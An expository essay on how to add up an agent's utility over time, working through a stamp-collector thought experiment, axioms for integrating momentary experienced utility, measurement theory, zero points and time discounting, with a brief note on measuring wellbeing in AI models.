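# Adding up an agent's utility over time when its values, losses and speed of experience change

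## Three ways to keep count of one agent's utility

Utility is a number that represents how good something is for an agent, or how strongly the agent prefers it. An agent here is anything that makes choices, such as a person, an animal, a government or a computer program. Total utility is the sum of these numbers over a period of time, such as a week or a life. People use totals to compare one period with another, for example a short happy life with a long dull one.

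Which meaning of "utility" we use matters when we add it up over time. In plain English the word means usefulness. Broome (1991) notes in *Utility* that Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, narrowed it to the tendency of a thing to produce pleasure or good, or to prevent pain. Nineteenth-century economists kept the link with pleasure, but their successors mostly use the word for a number that they infer from people's choices. A sum of pleasures over a year is at least intelligible, but it is much less clear what a sum of numbers inferred from choices would be.

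### Bob's logbook

A thought experiment from LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality and AI, shows how quickly the adding goes wrong. In *Total Utility is Illusionary*, a post of about 2014, PlatypusNinja describes a man called Bob who writes his total utility in a logbook every night. Bob collects stamps. He scores +1 each time he adds a stamp to his collection and −1 each time he removes one, and since he began at zero with an empty collection, his total equals the number of stamps he owns. Then a cinema opens, and Bob discovers that he likes films. He scores +10 for each one he sees. If $S(t)$ is the number of stamps he owns on night $t$ and $M(t)$ is the number of films he has seen by then, the logbook entry is

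$$B(t) = S(t) + 10\,M(t).$$

The second term is strange, as PlatypusNinja points out. Anyone could check $S(t)$ by counting the stamps, but $M(t)$ is a fact about history that has almost no effect on the present state of the world. PlatypusNinja says that Bob enjoys watching films but rarely thinks about them afterwards, so the term can't be explained as the value he places on his memories. If a hypnotist convinced him that he had watched ten billion films, he would write down a hundred billion units (plus the stamps) without having enjoyed any more time watching films.

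The two terms also follow different rules. Bob loses a point when a stamp leaves his collection, but he keeps the ten points for a film permanently because he cannot un-see it. The logbook therefore adds a net change for the stamps to an event count for the films. This works well enough until June 14, when Bob wakes up and no longer likes stamps. From then on, he loses a point for each stamp he adds and gains one for each he removes. PlatypusNinja offers two ways to score the earlier stamps and prefers neither.

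A commenter under the post instead suggests going through Bob's life week by week, finding the rate at which the things he finds pleasant add to the utility he experiences, and multiplying that rate by the duration. These things include watching films and collecting stamps, but also having watched films and owning stamps. A fire that burnt the collection would lower the rate in later weeks but would not change the total up to the fire.

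This idea is much older than the forum. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) quotes the economist Francis Edgeworth, who in 1881 imagined a perfect instrument that continually measures a person's pleasure and plots it as a curve. The quantity of happiness between two moments is the area between the curve and the zero line.

### The counts in symbols

Take a stretch of time from $0$ to $T$. Suppose the agent values several kinds of event, that an event of kind $i$ is worth $v_i$, and that it happens $n_i$ times. The event count is

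$$E = \sum_i v_i\, n_i .$$

It adds a fixed amount for each event and never takes anything back. For the net change, let $G$ be the sum of all gains, $D$ the sum of all losses, and $L(t)$ the level that they push up and down. Then

$$N = G - D = L(T) - L(0).$$

Only the two endpoints matter to it. Two collectors who both go from 40 stamps to 43 have the same net change, even if one of them sold everything in between and bought it back. The time integral needs instant utility, $u(t)$, which is how good or bad the agent's experience is at moment $t$, above or below a neutral zero:

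$$I = \int_0^T u(t)\,dt .$$

When $u(t)$ stays constant this is just rate times time.

(One can always squeeze films into a net change by inventing a level, $10\,M(t)$, that goes up and never down. Bob does this in his logbook. The level is then a running event count under another name.)

Suppose Bob starts a week with 40 stamps and has already seen five films. During the week he adds three stamps, removes none and sees one film. PlatypusNinja gives no durations, so we assume that Bob takes half an hour to mount each stamp, at $u = 2$ per hour, that the film lasts two hours, at $u = 5$ per hour, and that the rest of the week feels neutral.

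| | Event count | Net change | Time integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three stamps added | 3 × 1 = 3 | 43 − 40 = 3 | 3 × ½ h × 2 = 3 |
| One film seen | 1 × 10 = 10 | 60 − 50 = 10 | 2 h × 5 = 10 |
| Rest of the week | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 13 | 13 |

The agreement depends on convenient assumptions. The event count matches the net change because Bob lost nothing. The time integral matches both because the experience from each event integrates to exactly the +1 or +10 that Bob assigns to that event, and because nothing else feels good or bad to him.

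Without that last assumption, the integral can differ from the other two totals. If Bob also spends an hour every evening looking through his album, at $u = 1$ per hour, this adds 7 to the integral, bringing it to 20. The other two totals stay at 13 because he gains and loses no stamps by doing this. If instead he gives a stamp to a friend on Sunday, the event count stays at 13, the net change falls to 12, and the integral depends on how he feels about giving it away.

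The integral can also spread the utility of one event over a long period. *Back to Kahneman* (Read, 2024) uses the example of a party. The invitation gives pleasure, the party gives more, and fond memories add a little for years afterwards, all of which the integral counts. If Bob did savour his films later on, the integral would count that pleasure in the weeks when he felt it, whereas the logbook puts all ten points on the night of the film.

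Bob scores the moment of acquisition, and Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin point out that people likewise often judge a lasting state by the transition into it. For example, people estimate a paraplegic's well-being by thinking of the tragedy of becoming paraplegic, and they seem to judge some trades by the pang of giving a thing up rather than by the lasting state of having it or not. Kahneman (1999), in *Objective happiness*, adds that such judgments ignore adaptation. This is a reason to doubt the event count as a guide to how a life feels, but only for people whose pleasure comes mainly from having things rather than acquiring them. If Bob gets all his enjoyment from the half hour with the tweezers, +1 per stamp is a fair summary of it.

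### Experienced utility and decision utility

So far Bob's numbers have represented something that happens to him. Kahneman and his co-authors call this experienced utility, which is how good or bad an experience is for the agent while it happens. They contrast it with decision utility, the weight an outcome has in the agent's choices, which an observer infers from those choices.

Their example, which they credit to Paul Romer, is a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. The right one works normally. The left one gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast, and his gasp and the jerk of his hand show that it hurts. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters. They have the same decision utility for him but different experienced utilities.

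Suppose each breakfast is worth +1 and each shock −3, and the patient uses each toaster on five mornings out of ten. His experienced total is 10 − 15 = −5, whereas using only the right-hand toaster would have given him +10. A function that describes his choices assigns both toasters the same number, which can be any number.

According to Kahneman and colleagues, economists set experienced utility aside for two reasons. The first was that nobody can observe or measure a private feeling. The paper responds by comparing pleasure with loudness and felt temperature, which are just as subjective and which psychologists measure routinely. The second was that choices already contain all the information, since a rational agent who wants pleasant experiences will choose them, but the toasters are a counterexample to this.

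Its claims for experienced utility are still modest, since the analysis applies only where "a separate value judgment" has already made experience the relevant standard. Read shows why one might withhold that judgment. The van Gogh of legend struggled all his life for no reward, and his total experienced utility may well have been lower than that of an unremarkable contemporary. He might have chosen the struggle anyway, in which case his choice would conflict with the ranking by experienced utility. Unlike in the example of the amnesiac's kitchen, it is far from obvious that the choice is the mistake.

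### Why a utility function is not a tally

Decision theory, the study of how an agent's beliefs and preferences should guide its choices, uses "utility" in the second sense. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a function $u$ represents an agent's preferences when $u(A) \le u(B)$ holds exactly if the agent finds $B$ at least as preferable as $A$. This only ranks the options. To measure the distances between them as well, the theory uses lotteries. Suppose you prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and you are indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a ¾ chance of Cardiff and a ¼ chance of Amsterdam. Then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's, so Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff can have utilities of 0, ¾ and 1, or of 1, 4 and 5. Any rescaling $u' = a\,u + b$ with $a > 0$ represents the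 same preferences, so no option has an absolute utility.

A running total of utility needs a fixed zero, because shifting every stage's utility by the same amount can change which life has the higher total. Schwarz gives an example in *Aggregating utility across time*. A long life of eleven stages worth 1 each totals 11 and beats a short life with a single stage worth 10. Subtracting 2 from every stage should change nothing if the zero is arbitrary, but the long life then totals −11 and the short one 8. Preferences alone don't supply a fixed zero, but experienced utility may have one in the feeling that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, as Kahneman and colleagues argue.

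Schwarz notes that AI researchers often model an agent as receiving utility at each stage and sum those amounts. Philosophers and economic theorists more commonly give one utility to the whole outcome. Schwarz, who wants the outcome to include its history, says that this number measures how much the agent prefers that sequence to others, not the sum of how much the agent likes each stage on reaching it. A commenter on Bob's case similarly argues that the utility function has to cover everything the agent cares about, including future events, so it makes no sense to ask how much utility Bob is having on a particular Tuesday. On this reading, the +10 for a film is a comparison between two histories that differ by one film, rather than an amount Bob receives on the night he watches it.

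This also explains why a visit to the hypnotist does nothing for Bob if his preferences are about watching films, however good his logbook looks afterwards. Soares (2015) makes a similar point in *The Stamp Collector*, which imagines a robot that uses its sensors to build a model of the world, predicts how many stamps each available action would lead to, and takes the action it predicts will lead to the most. Soares argues that it is a mistake to describe the robot as maximising an internal stamp counter, because it selects actions by their predicted effect on actual stamps.

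Economists have disagreed since the 1950s about whether decision utility measures how good each outcome is for the agent. John Harsanyi thought that the utilities inferred from choices under risk express the importance people attach to their various needs. Kenneth Arrow thought they have no special ethical significance, because one could just as well square every utility and describe the same person as maximising the expected square root of the new numbers. Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, sides with Arrow on this point and suspects that the double meaning of "utility" misled many economists.

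Broome describes a person whose day is good in proportion to the hours she spends on philosophy. She may reasonably prefer one hour for certain to an even gamble between two hours and none. If she does, her decision utility for two hours is less than twice her decision utility for one (setting no hours at zero), even though the second hour is just as good for her as the first. Her decision utility curves because she is cautious about risk, and an integral of her experience would not reflect that caution.

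### What the quiet week takes for granted

Bob's counts agreed at 13 because the week was uneventful. He lost nothing, so there was no need to decide whether losing a stamp cancels the pleasure it gave or only ends it. The integral used clock hours, and it is unclear whether two hours at 5 per hour should still count as 10 if Bob's mind runs at twice its usual speed during the film. He also valued stamps the same on Sunday as on Monday. But after June 14 he has two conflicting sets of scores for the same album, and the notation above does not specify which set applies to which weeks.

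PlatypusNinja's response is to give up on the total, which "just isn't very useful", and to look only at the difference each decision makes. Bob already has a clear score for every act, the sum of the scores doesn't track how happy he feels, and it is hard to see what he gains by keeping it. PlatypusNinja suspects that the confusion comes from AI design. A programmer can begin with the total, say "the number of balls you have placed in this bucket", and let the machine work out what each action is worth. With a person one begins at the other end, with values that attach to particular acts and may change overnight, and nothing guarantees that these add up to a meaningful quantity. (Even the bucket is less clear than it looks. The phrase could mean the number of times the machine has put a ball in, which is an event count, or the number of those balls in there now, which is a net change.)

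One commenter objects that hardly anyone, utilitarian or not, wants to add up utility the way Bob does. The objection has some force, because Bob's logbook fails partly by adding two unlike things, and a time integral of his experience would not do that. The commenter who proposed the integral accordingly treats the total as a real quantity that Bob can misjudge, whatever he writes in the logbook.

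## Adding up momentary utility and what the sum assumes

The commenter who wanted to go through Bob's life week by week multiplied a rate of utility by a duration and added up the results. That seems the obvious way to combine a quantity that varies over time, but one could also take the average, take the best moment, or count the last hour double. Kahneman and colleagues argue for the integral by listing a few assumptions about when one stretch of experience is better than another, and proving that anyone who accepts them must rank experiences by an integral. Anyone who dislikes the integral can then look for an assumption to reject.

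### The axioms

The theory takes instant utility as its input. A utility profile is the curve of instant utility over an episode, with time measured from the episode's start, so a profile has a length but no date. Profiles can be joined end to end. A two-hour profile followed by a three-hour one makes a five-hour profile. An outcome may also consist of several separate episodes, such as a safari in Kenya and the slide shows that come after it. Its profile then joins the profiles of those episodes and leaves out the time between them.

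Total utility ranks profiles from worse to better. Kahneman and colleagues place three conditions, or axioms, on the ranking:

1. Joining a neutral profile (one in which every moment feels neither good nor bad) to another profile does not change the total utility.
2. Raising instant utility never lowers total utility.
3. Replacing one part of a joined profile by a part with higher total utility raises the total utility of the whole.

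The third assumption matters most because it implies the separability of times. If one Saturday is better than another on its own, it is still better after any Friday and before any Sunday. This would be plainly false of activities. In the paper's own counterexample, whether a strenuous walk is better than an afternoon with a book depends on whether you spent the morning playing tennis or sitting at a computer. But a utility profile records how the walk feels, and the walk feels worse if the tennis has worn you out. The afternoon's utility already includes the morning's effect, so there is no need to count it again.

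Time neutrality enters through the way profiles measure time, not through a numbered axiom. Profiles record elapsed time but not dates, so an hour at a given level counts the same whenever it happens. Time neutrality also appears as a corollary, which states that total utility depends only on how much time the person spends at each level of instant utility, so reordering the moments doesn't change the total.

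The first theorem says what follows from the three axioms, given some technical conditions (the ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, and there is a longest possible duration). There is a function $v$, which never decreases and has $v(0)=0$, such that one profile ranks above another exactly when it has the larger value of

$$\int v(u(t))\,dt .$$

This is not yet the integral of instant utility from Bob's table. The function $v$ can bend, so that a moment at −10 counts four times as much as a moment at −5. To straighten it, we need a fourth axiom: if we raise instant utility by the same constant, for equally long, in two profiles, their ranking stays the same. The second theorem says that Axioms 1, 2 and 4 hold exactly when total utility ranks profiles by $\int u(t)\,dt$. (Axiom 3 drops off the list because, for profiles made of constant steps, the others imply it.)

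Both theorems establish only a ranking. Squaring or doubling a set of positive totals would leave the ranking unchanged, so the theorems don't yet justify saying that Saturday and Sunday together contain 13 units. To justify that, the appendix adds another axiom, that the total utility of two joined profiles is the sum of their separate totals, which is almost what we wanted to establish.

### How the proof works

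To outline the proof, we first pad every profile with neutral experience until it reaches the longest possible duration. By Axiom 1 the padding makes no difference, so we can compare episodes of unequal length as if they were equally long. We then cut that duration into $n \geq 3$ equal slices and consider only profiles that are constant within each slice. Such a profile is a list of numbers $(x_1,\dots,x_n)$.

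By Axiom 3, the ranking of two lists does not depend on a beginning or an end that they share. An earlier theorem by the economist W. M. Gorman strengthens this to any slices that they share, wherever those fall, and supplies functions $V_1,\dots,V_n$ such that the lists rank by

$$V_1(x_1)+V_2(x_2)+\dots+V_n(x_n).$$

This step also works for things other than pleasure. The textbook chapter *Separability* gives the general version, which Gérard Debreu proved in 1960. Suppose you rank flats by size, location and price, and your ranking of any two flats never depends on the features they have in common. Then you can score each feature separately and add the scores. Debreu's result also needs at least three features, which is why there are three slices.

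So far the first slice could still count ten times as much as the last. Axiom 1 rules this out. An hour at level $x$ followed by neutral hours is worth the same as the hour alone, and so is the same hour with neutral hours in front of it. Hence

$$(x,0,\dots,0)\sim(0,x,0,\dots,0)\sim\dots\sim(0,\dots,0,x),$$

where $\sim$ means "equally good", and all the $V_j$ must be the same function. An axiom that looks like a harmless remark about padding therefore does the work of time neutrality. Someone who prefers to have her good hour early already rejects Axiom 1.

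The remaining steps are routine. Dividing the common function by the length of a slice gives $v$, Axiom 2 ensures that $v$ never decreases, and the sum becomes an integral as the slice length goes to zero.

For the second theorem, take a profile that stays at $x$ for its first half and is neutral for its second, and compare it with an exact copy. Now add a small amount $\varepsilon$ to the first half of one and to the second half of the other. Axiom 4 says they are still equally good, so

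$$v(x+\varepsilon)+v(0)=v(x)+v(\varepsilon).$$

Since $v(0)=0$, we get $v(x+\varepsilon)=v(x)+v(\varepsilon)$ for all $x$ and $\varepsilon$. The only non-decreasing functions that satisfy this are straight lines through zero.

### A concert and a walk

Suppose a concert lasts two hours at $u=6$ and a walk lasts five hours at $u=3$. Padding the concert with zeros to match the walk's length gives hourly utilities of $(6,6,0,0,0)$ for the concert and $(3,3,3,3,3)$ for the walk. Which is better depends on what the numbers 6 and 3 mean.

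| How we read the numbers | Concert (2 h) | Walk (5 h) | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they stand | 2 × 6 = 12 | 5 × 3 = 15 | Walk |
| Unit halved, so every number doubles | 2 × 12 = 24 | 5 × 6 = 30 | Walk |
| Bent by $v(u)=u^2$ | 2 × 36 = 72 | 5 × 9 = 45 | Concert |
| Zero moved up by 2 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 5 × 1 = 5 | Concert |

If instant utility is on an ordinal scale, the numbers show only that a moment of the concert is better than a moment of the walk. 36 and 9 would show the same thing as 6 and 3, so we cannot settle the comparison from the numbers alone. Nebel (2023), in *The Sum of Well-Being*, uses the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which scratches which, to illustrate the general problem. Diamond's number is the sum of topaz's and gypsum's, but there is no sense in which diamond is as hard as the two put together.

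In the first theorem, $v$ is still unique apart from its unit, and we can find it by trading intensity against time. In *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, Mitrouchev (2023) describes a planner who judges that one minute of pain at −5 is as bad as two minutes at −3. Then −5 must count twice as much as −3, regardless of the original labels. In our example, someone who thinks an hour of the concert is worth three hours of the walk has $v(6)=3\,v(3)$. The concert then comes to $6\,v(3)$ and the walk to $5\,v(3)$, so the concert has the higher total. To make these trades, someone has to judge durations as well as moments.

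On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, differences are meaningful too, but the zero is a convention. The last row of the table repeats Schwarz's reversal of the long and the short life, and here we can work out where it happens. Raising the zero by $c$ takes $2c$ from the concert and $5c$ from the walk, so the walk's lead shrinks from 3 to $3-3c$ and is gone at $c=1$. More generally, if two episodes have totals $U_A$ and $U_B$ and different durations $d_A$ and $d_B$, they change places as the zero passes

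$$c=\frac{U_B-U_A}{d_B-d_A}.$$

When two episodes last equally long, shifting the zero changes both totals by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. The arbitrary choice of zero can therefore go unnoticed while we compare episodes of equal length, such as one Tuesday with another, but it can change the ranking when one option lasts longer.

Nebel finds the same pattern when adding utility across people instead of hours. An interval scale is enough to rank outcomes by their sums when the population is fixed, but whether an extra person raises the sum depends on where zero is. He argues that even with a fixed population, a consistent ranking doesn't show that there is such a thing as the sum. Ranking people by the logarithm of their height gives the same order in inches and in metres, but it doesn't follow that there is such a thing as the logarithm of a person's height.

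Summing utility over periods of different lengths therefore requires a ratio scale, such as grams or metres, where zero means none of the quantity and we choose only the unit.

### Where the zero comes from

Kahneman and colleagues support their idea of a neutral feeling with a standard demonstration about temperature. A subject puts one hand in each of two pails of warm water, one warmer than the other. After a while, neither hand feels hot or cold. The temperature that feels neutral differs between the hands, but the neutral feeling is the same in both. The researchers expect pleasure and pain to work the same way.

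Mitrouchev doubts that the neutral point stays fixed over a life. Someone who becomes rich enough to eat caviar may stop enjoying tuna. On the theory, this is not a problem, because her experience of tuna has moved towards neutral while neutral itself has stayed the same. But we learn about this change from her reports, which would look the same if she enjoyed tuna as much as ever and had merely started to rate it more strictly. A short experiment leaves little time for this to happen, but over decades it could be a serious problem. Kahneman and colleagues concede that the scale probably doesn't stay calibrated as, for example, a baby grows into an adult.

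It is also unclear what would make a given level the real zero. Nebel lists several candidates that philosophers have proposed for whole lives, including the value of never existing and the value of a life that adding more of the same makes neither better nor worse. Calling one of these levels zero isn't enough. Even if we all agreed to call the freezing point of water zero temperature, a sum of two readings would still be a sum of distances from the freezing point.

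### Joining up the segments of a life

Nebel therefore asks how we come to have a true zero for length. Take a set of rods. Write $a \succeq b$ when rod $a$ is at least as long as rod $b$, and $a \circ b$ for the rod we get by laying the two end to end. Lengths add up because the rods satisfy five conditions, the axioms of extensive measurement:

- **Transitivity:** if $a \succeq b$ and $b \succeq c$, then $a \succeq c$.
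- **Completeness:** for any two rods, $a \succeq b$ or $b \succeq a$.
- **Weak associativity:** $a\circ(b\circ c)$ and $(a\circ b)\circ c$ are equally long.
- **Independence:** $a \succeq b$ exactly when $a\circ c \succeq b\circ c$, and exactly when $c\circ a \succeq c\circ b$.
- **Archimedean axiom:** if $a$ is longer than $b$, then for any rods $c$ and $d$ there is some number $n$ such that $n$ copies of $a$ joined to $c$ are at least as long as $n$ copies of $b$ joined to $d$.

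Together these are necessary and sufficient for a function $u$ that gives higher numbers to longer rods and satisfies

$$u(a\circ b)=u(a)+u(b).$$

When measuring length, we can choose only the unit. Zero is already fixed as the length of anything that leaves any rod's length unchanged when joined to it.

Segments of lives now take the place of rods. Let $a \succeq b$ mean that segment $a$ is at least as good for a person to live through as segment $b$, and let $a \circ b$ be a longer segment that starts with one and continues with the other. Some pairs don't fit together, as the last moments of Joan of Arc can hardly lead into part of Jerry Garcia's childhood, so Nebel allows substitutes that do fit and are just as good for the person as the originals. If the five axioms hold, the value of a life is the sum of the values of its segments, and a segment has value zero if it makes no life better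 or worse. Such a segment is the neutral profile of 1997 again, reached by a different argument that doesn't assume only feelings matter.

Nebel accepts the first three axioms, though he acknowledges that Completeness is controversial because many philosophers believe some goods are incomparable. He is more worried about the other two axioms.

Independence excludes any concern for how segments relate to each other. A life of working to become an astronaut and then succeeding may be better than one where the same success follows an equally good but unrelated segment. Some people also think a life that improves is better than one that declines, even when both contain the same segments.

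The Archimedean axiom implies that enough of something barely good outweighs anything. Eighty wonderful years at 100 units a year total 8,000 units. Years that are only just worth living, at 0.1 units each, exceed that total after 80,000 years. The 1997 theory avoids this comparison only because it sets a maximum duration. Within that limit, it still implies that some number of mildly pleasant hours outweighs one splendid hour.

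If we drop the Archimedean axiom but keep Independence, we can say that no amount of the barely good life, $z$, can match the wonderful life, $a$. But Nebel shows that a few minutes of the wonderful life would then be better than any length of the barely good one, which is harder to believe than the original claim. Suppose we cut the wonderful life into a million equally good pieces. If one piece were no better than some number $k$ of $z$-segments, then by Independence we could replace the pieces one at a time with $k$ $z$-segments each, and the whole life would be no better than a million times $k$ of them. So if the whole life is better than any number of $z$-segments, each piece must be too.

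How much these objections matter depends on what we think is good for a person. A hedonist, who holds that only pleasure and pain matter, can answer the astronaut case fairly easily. If the achievement feels no better because of the years of toil, nothing is missing from the sum, and if it does feel better, that segment gets a higher score. The Archimedean axiom remains a difficulty for the hedonist, and caring only about pleasure doesn't guarantee separability either. *Separability* points out that someone who cares only about pleasure might reasonably prefer a fairly constant level to wild swings.

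Nebel also considers a way of adding that doesn't divide a life into periods. Suppose some facts are good or bad for you in the most basic way. To illustrate, the fact that you had a happy childhood might be worth +10, that you had a sad adulthood −6, and that your life went downhill −3. The sum is 1, and it includes the shape of the life because the shape is one of the items. But this is no longer a time integral, because the −3 doesn't belong to any particular time. The method also requires that, for any such collection of facts, we can find equally good ones that don't interact and could all hold for one person. If the most important goods in a life consist in how its parts relate, there may be no such substitutes.

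Nebel is unsure whether the commitments are worth accepting. He objects mainly to the habit of taking the sum for granted, and does not conclude that sums of well-being don't exist.

### Objections to taking moments one by one

Mitrouchev argues against separability using the example of a football match and a beer. If John plays first, the match has a utility of 6 and his well-earned beer 7, for a total of 13. If he drinks first, the beer has a utility of 5 and running on a full stomach −3, for a total of 2. Mitrouchev concludes that the order of the moments affects the total.

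The order of the match and the beer affects which moments John gets. Playing first gives him the profile $(6,7)$ and drinking first gives him $(5,-3)$. But the axiom is about whether order matters in itself, and to test that we would have to compare $(6,7)$ with $(7,6)$, which the example doesn't do. Mitrouchev knows this reply and isn't satisfied with it. He proposes applying separability only to episodes far enough apart that neither affects how the other feels, such as a match one week and a beer the next. That restriction would make sense if we wanted to move events around a calendar and keep their old scores, but the theory doesn't allow that anyway, since a new schedule requires new measurements.

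Mitrouchev also treats the irrelevance of order as part of separability, but distinguishing them is useful. If today's utility counts fully and tomorrow's counts half, ten units today add more to the total than ten units tomorrow, so order matters. Each day's contribution still doesn't depend on what happens on the other day, so one can give up time neutrality without giving up separability.

Mitrouchev objects to neutrality itself with the example of a man whose momentary utility is −2 when he gets up for work and 7 when he comes home to play with his cat. Mitrouchev suggests that the evening hours should weigh more because the man cares more about them. But they already count for more, at 7 against −2, and a further weight would count the same enjoyment twice. If he minds the mornings less than that, the −2 should be corrected. Mitrouchev himself brings up Derek Parfit's example of a person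 who is indifferent to any pain that falls on a future Tuesday, and who would choose agony on Tuesday over a much milder operation on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational because the day of the week is no reason for it, but Mitrouchev wonders whether we always need a reason. His stronger point is that weighting all times equally is as much an ethical judgment as weighting them unequally. Kahneman and colleagues say only that neutrality "appears most appropriate" for experienced utility, and concede that one could formulate other models.

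In a 2018 interview, Kahneman said he had become convinced that people want to be satisfied with the story of their lives more than they want to be happy from moment to moment. Perhaps, then, we should add up remembered utility, or go back to people's choices. Mitrouchev cites a study by Akay and co-authors which found that the choices of British households agreed, on average, with what would maximise their reported well-being. But many individuals could still choose wrongly even if choices agree on average, and we still couldn't tell from choices where zero is. The integral already includes the pleasure that memories give, as it did with Read's party.

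Read raises two further difficulties. The first is that the measurement may not be comprehensive. If you ask a guest how happy she is, she may tell you how much she is enjoying the party and leave out the medical result she is waiting for. A pain scale may likewise miss fear, hope or even curiosity. The best reply is that this is a fault in the instrument, and we can ask a better question. Even so, a total computed from today's ratings may measure something narrower than experience.

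The other difficulty is that episodes may not be independent. Read can't think of an episode that we could insert into any life without changing the other episodes in it. A bad hour in hospital affects how you feel about the next appointment, and a good party changes the following week. If episodes affect each other like this, we can't assign each one a fixed value, and we may have to integrate over the entire life.

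Read's point is about cause and effect, whereas separability concerns how we value a period once we know how it feels. His point can therefore be true even if all the 1997 axioms hold. We can address it by comparing the whole future with the party to the whole future without it, and taking the difference as the party's value. If the party adds 8 units on the night, subtracts 3 the next morning and later adds 1 through fond memories, it is worth 6. This method is sound, but it requires predicting everything the party changes, and measuring utility only during the party, from eight until midnight, doesn't provide that prediction.

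### Counting later moments for less

Economists usually reject time neutrality and discount the future. *Separability* derives the standard formula from two assumptions. The first is strong separability, which says that the ranking of two streams never depends on the days they have in common. The second is stationarity: if you prefer one stream to another, you still do when both begin a day later, after the same first day. With $A_k$ for what happens on day $k$, the value of a stream is then

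$$V_1(A_1)+\delta\,V_1(A_2)+\delta^2\,V_1(A_3)+\dots$$

for some fixed number $\delta$. Neutrality is the special case $\delta=1$. If $\delta=\tfrac12$ per day, a pleasure tomorrow is worth half as much as the same pleasure today.

Discounting can change whether the total is positive or negative. Suppose an evening of drinking gives three hours at +4 and the next day gives eight hours at −2. Without discounting, the total is 12 − 16 = −4. If we discount the next day by $\delta=\tfrac12$, the total becomes 12 − 8 = +4, which favours drinking. Kahneman and colleagues object to discounting partly because it favours self-destructive acts of this kind. They also argue that it has no place in a measure of experience. People make choices at a particular time, from which later things look smaller, but the total utility of an episode is the same whenever we calculate it.

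Governments also discount. *Separating Discounting from Changing Utility* (Webb, 2026) reports that the United States currently recommends a constant 2 per cent a year for public projects. The United Kingdom uses 3.5 per cent for the first thirty years, 3 per cent up to year 75 and 2.5 per cent after that. These schedules stay in force as the people who apply them are replaced by others with different ideas about what is good. Webb asks what principle could justify keeping the weights fixed while the utilities change.

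In his model, someone who decides at time $a$ has a current utility function $u_a$ for outcomes and a discount function $D$. The function $D$ starts at 1 for no delay and falls towards 0, and $D(t)$ is the share of all the weight that lies further off than $t$. A period from $s$ to $t$ therefore gets the weight

$$D(s-a)-D(t-a).$$

The decision maker multiplies the current utility of each outcome by the weight of the period in which it occurs, then adds the results. The subscript on $u_a$ shows that tastes may differ between decision times. $D$ has no subscript, so the weights depend only on the delay.

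Webb separates the two with what he calls time tradeoffs. He takes two streams that the decision maker ranks equally, where one contains a mediocre outcome in one period and the other contains the same outcome in a different period. He then improves that outcome by the same step in both streams. If the decision maker still ranks the streams equally, the two periods carry equal weight. The method works for any outcomes, as long as the decision maker currently regards the step as an improvement.

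*Time tradeoff invariance* is the condition that if two periods carry equal weight for someone deciding now, the same two periods shifted ten years later carry equal weight for someone deciding ten years from now. Webb proves that this condition, together with some basic ones, holds exactly when the same discount function applies to all decision makers, even if their utilities differ. A government that fixes its discount schedule in advance implicitly commits itself to this principle.

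A constant rate needs one more condition, *time tradeoff consistency*, which requires that two calendar periods with equal weight still have equal weight when only the date of the decision changes. Suppose the weight of all time more than $t$ years ahead, $D(t)$, halves every ten years, so that $D(10)=\tfrac12$ and $D(20)=\tfrac14$. Seen from year 0, the decade from year 10 to year 20 weighs a quarter, and so does all the time after year 20. Seen from year 10, each weighs a half, so they are still equal, as the condition requires.

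Suppose instead that the rate declines with delay, for example $D(t)=1/(1+t/10)$. From year 0, the period from year 10 to year 30 weighs ½ − ¼ = ¼, and everything after year 30 also weighs ¼. From year 10, the nearer period weighs 1 − ⅓ = ⅔ and the later one only ⅓. The two periods began with equal weight, but after ten years the nearer one weighs twice as much, although nobody's tastes have changed. A declining schedule such as the British one must violate consistency somewhere. A person who prefers £105 in eleven days to £100 in ten, but takes the £100 when the tenth day arrives, shows the same inconsistency on a small scale.

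In Webb's formula, whoever is in charge applies their own current utility to the entire future, as if they would stay in charge forever, so the result is not a running total of what successive decision makers enjoy. On June 13 Bob would score all his future stamps at +1, and on June 15 he would score them all at −1, with the same discount weights both times. The model does not combine these two totals.

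In Webb's theorem, the current utilities are unique only up to unit and zero, but the choice of zero doesn't affect the ranking. Every stream runs forever and the weights always sum to 1, so adding a constant to all the utilities raises the value of every stream by that constant. The choice of zero mattered for the concert and the walk because their durations differed. The problem remains for an agent whose existence may end. To compare a short life with a long one in this framework, one has to enter something for the time after death, and the utility of that entry serves as the zero.

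Webb's $D$ must shrink to zero, which also rules out time neutrality as a special case. Shrinking weights are hard to avoid over an unlimited future, because with equal weights, one unit a day and two units a day both add up to infinity. Kahneman and his co-authors avoid this problem by limiting duration, as they did with the extreme trade between lives.

### Scores and a zero in AI models

Ren and colleagues (2026) made the closest measurement in AI systems, estimating an "experienced utility" and its zero point in 56 models. They claim to measure functional wellbeing and leave open whether the models are conscious.

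An integral requires scores with a zero, and it would also need a duration for whatever each score describes. The zero would have to pass the test in Axiom 1, which is that adding something with a score of zero should not change the score of everything else. One could check additivity by scoring two stretches of a model's activity separately and then scoring them joined. If stretches at 4 and 6 score 10 when joined, that is some evidence for a sum. If they score 5, the numbers behave like an average, and adding them up over a day would give a figure that depends on how finely one divides the day. A mismatch wouldn't be conclusive, though, since the second stretch may go differently after the first, as John's match does after the beer.

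## What a loss takes away

Suppose Bob buys a hundred stamps at the start of a ten-week period, and owning them gives him 2 units of pleasure a week. At the end of week 4 a fire burns the whole collection. Nothing else in the ten weeks feels good or bad to him.

At +1 per stamp, the event count is 100 and stays at 100 after the fire. The net change is 100 − 100 = 0, the same as if Bob had never owned a stamp. The time integral is 4 × 2 = 8, the pleasure he had before the fire. Without the fire it would have been 10 × 2 = 20, so the fire reduces it by 12.

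Bob had 8 units of utility and missed out on 12. He can't show this distinction in his logbook, because the only way to enter a loss there is to subtract it from the utility already recorded.

### Why gains minus losses leave only the endpoints

The zero follows from the identity for net change, $G - D = L(T) - L(0)$, which is easy to prove. Let $L_0, L_1, \dots, L_n$ be the number of stamps Bob owns at the start and after each of $n$ changes. Each gain or loss is a difference $L_k - L_{k-1}$, so

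$$G - D = (L_1 - L_0) + (L_2 - L_1) + \dots + (L_n - L_{n-1}) = L_n - L_0 .$$

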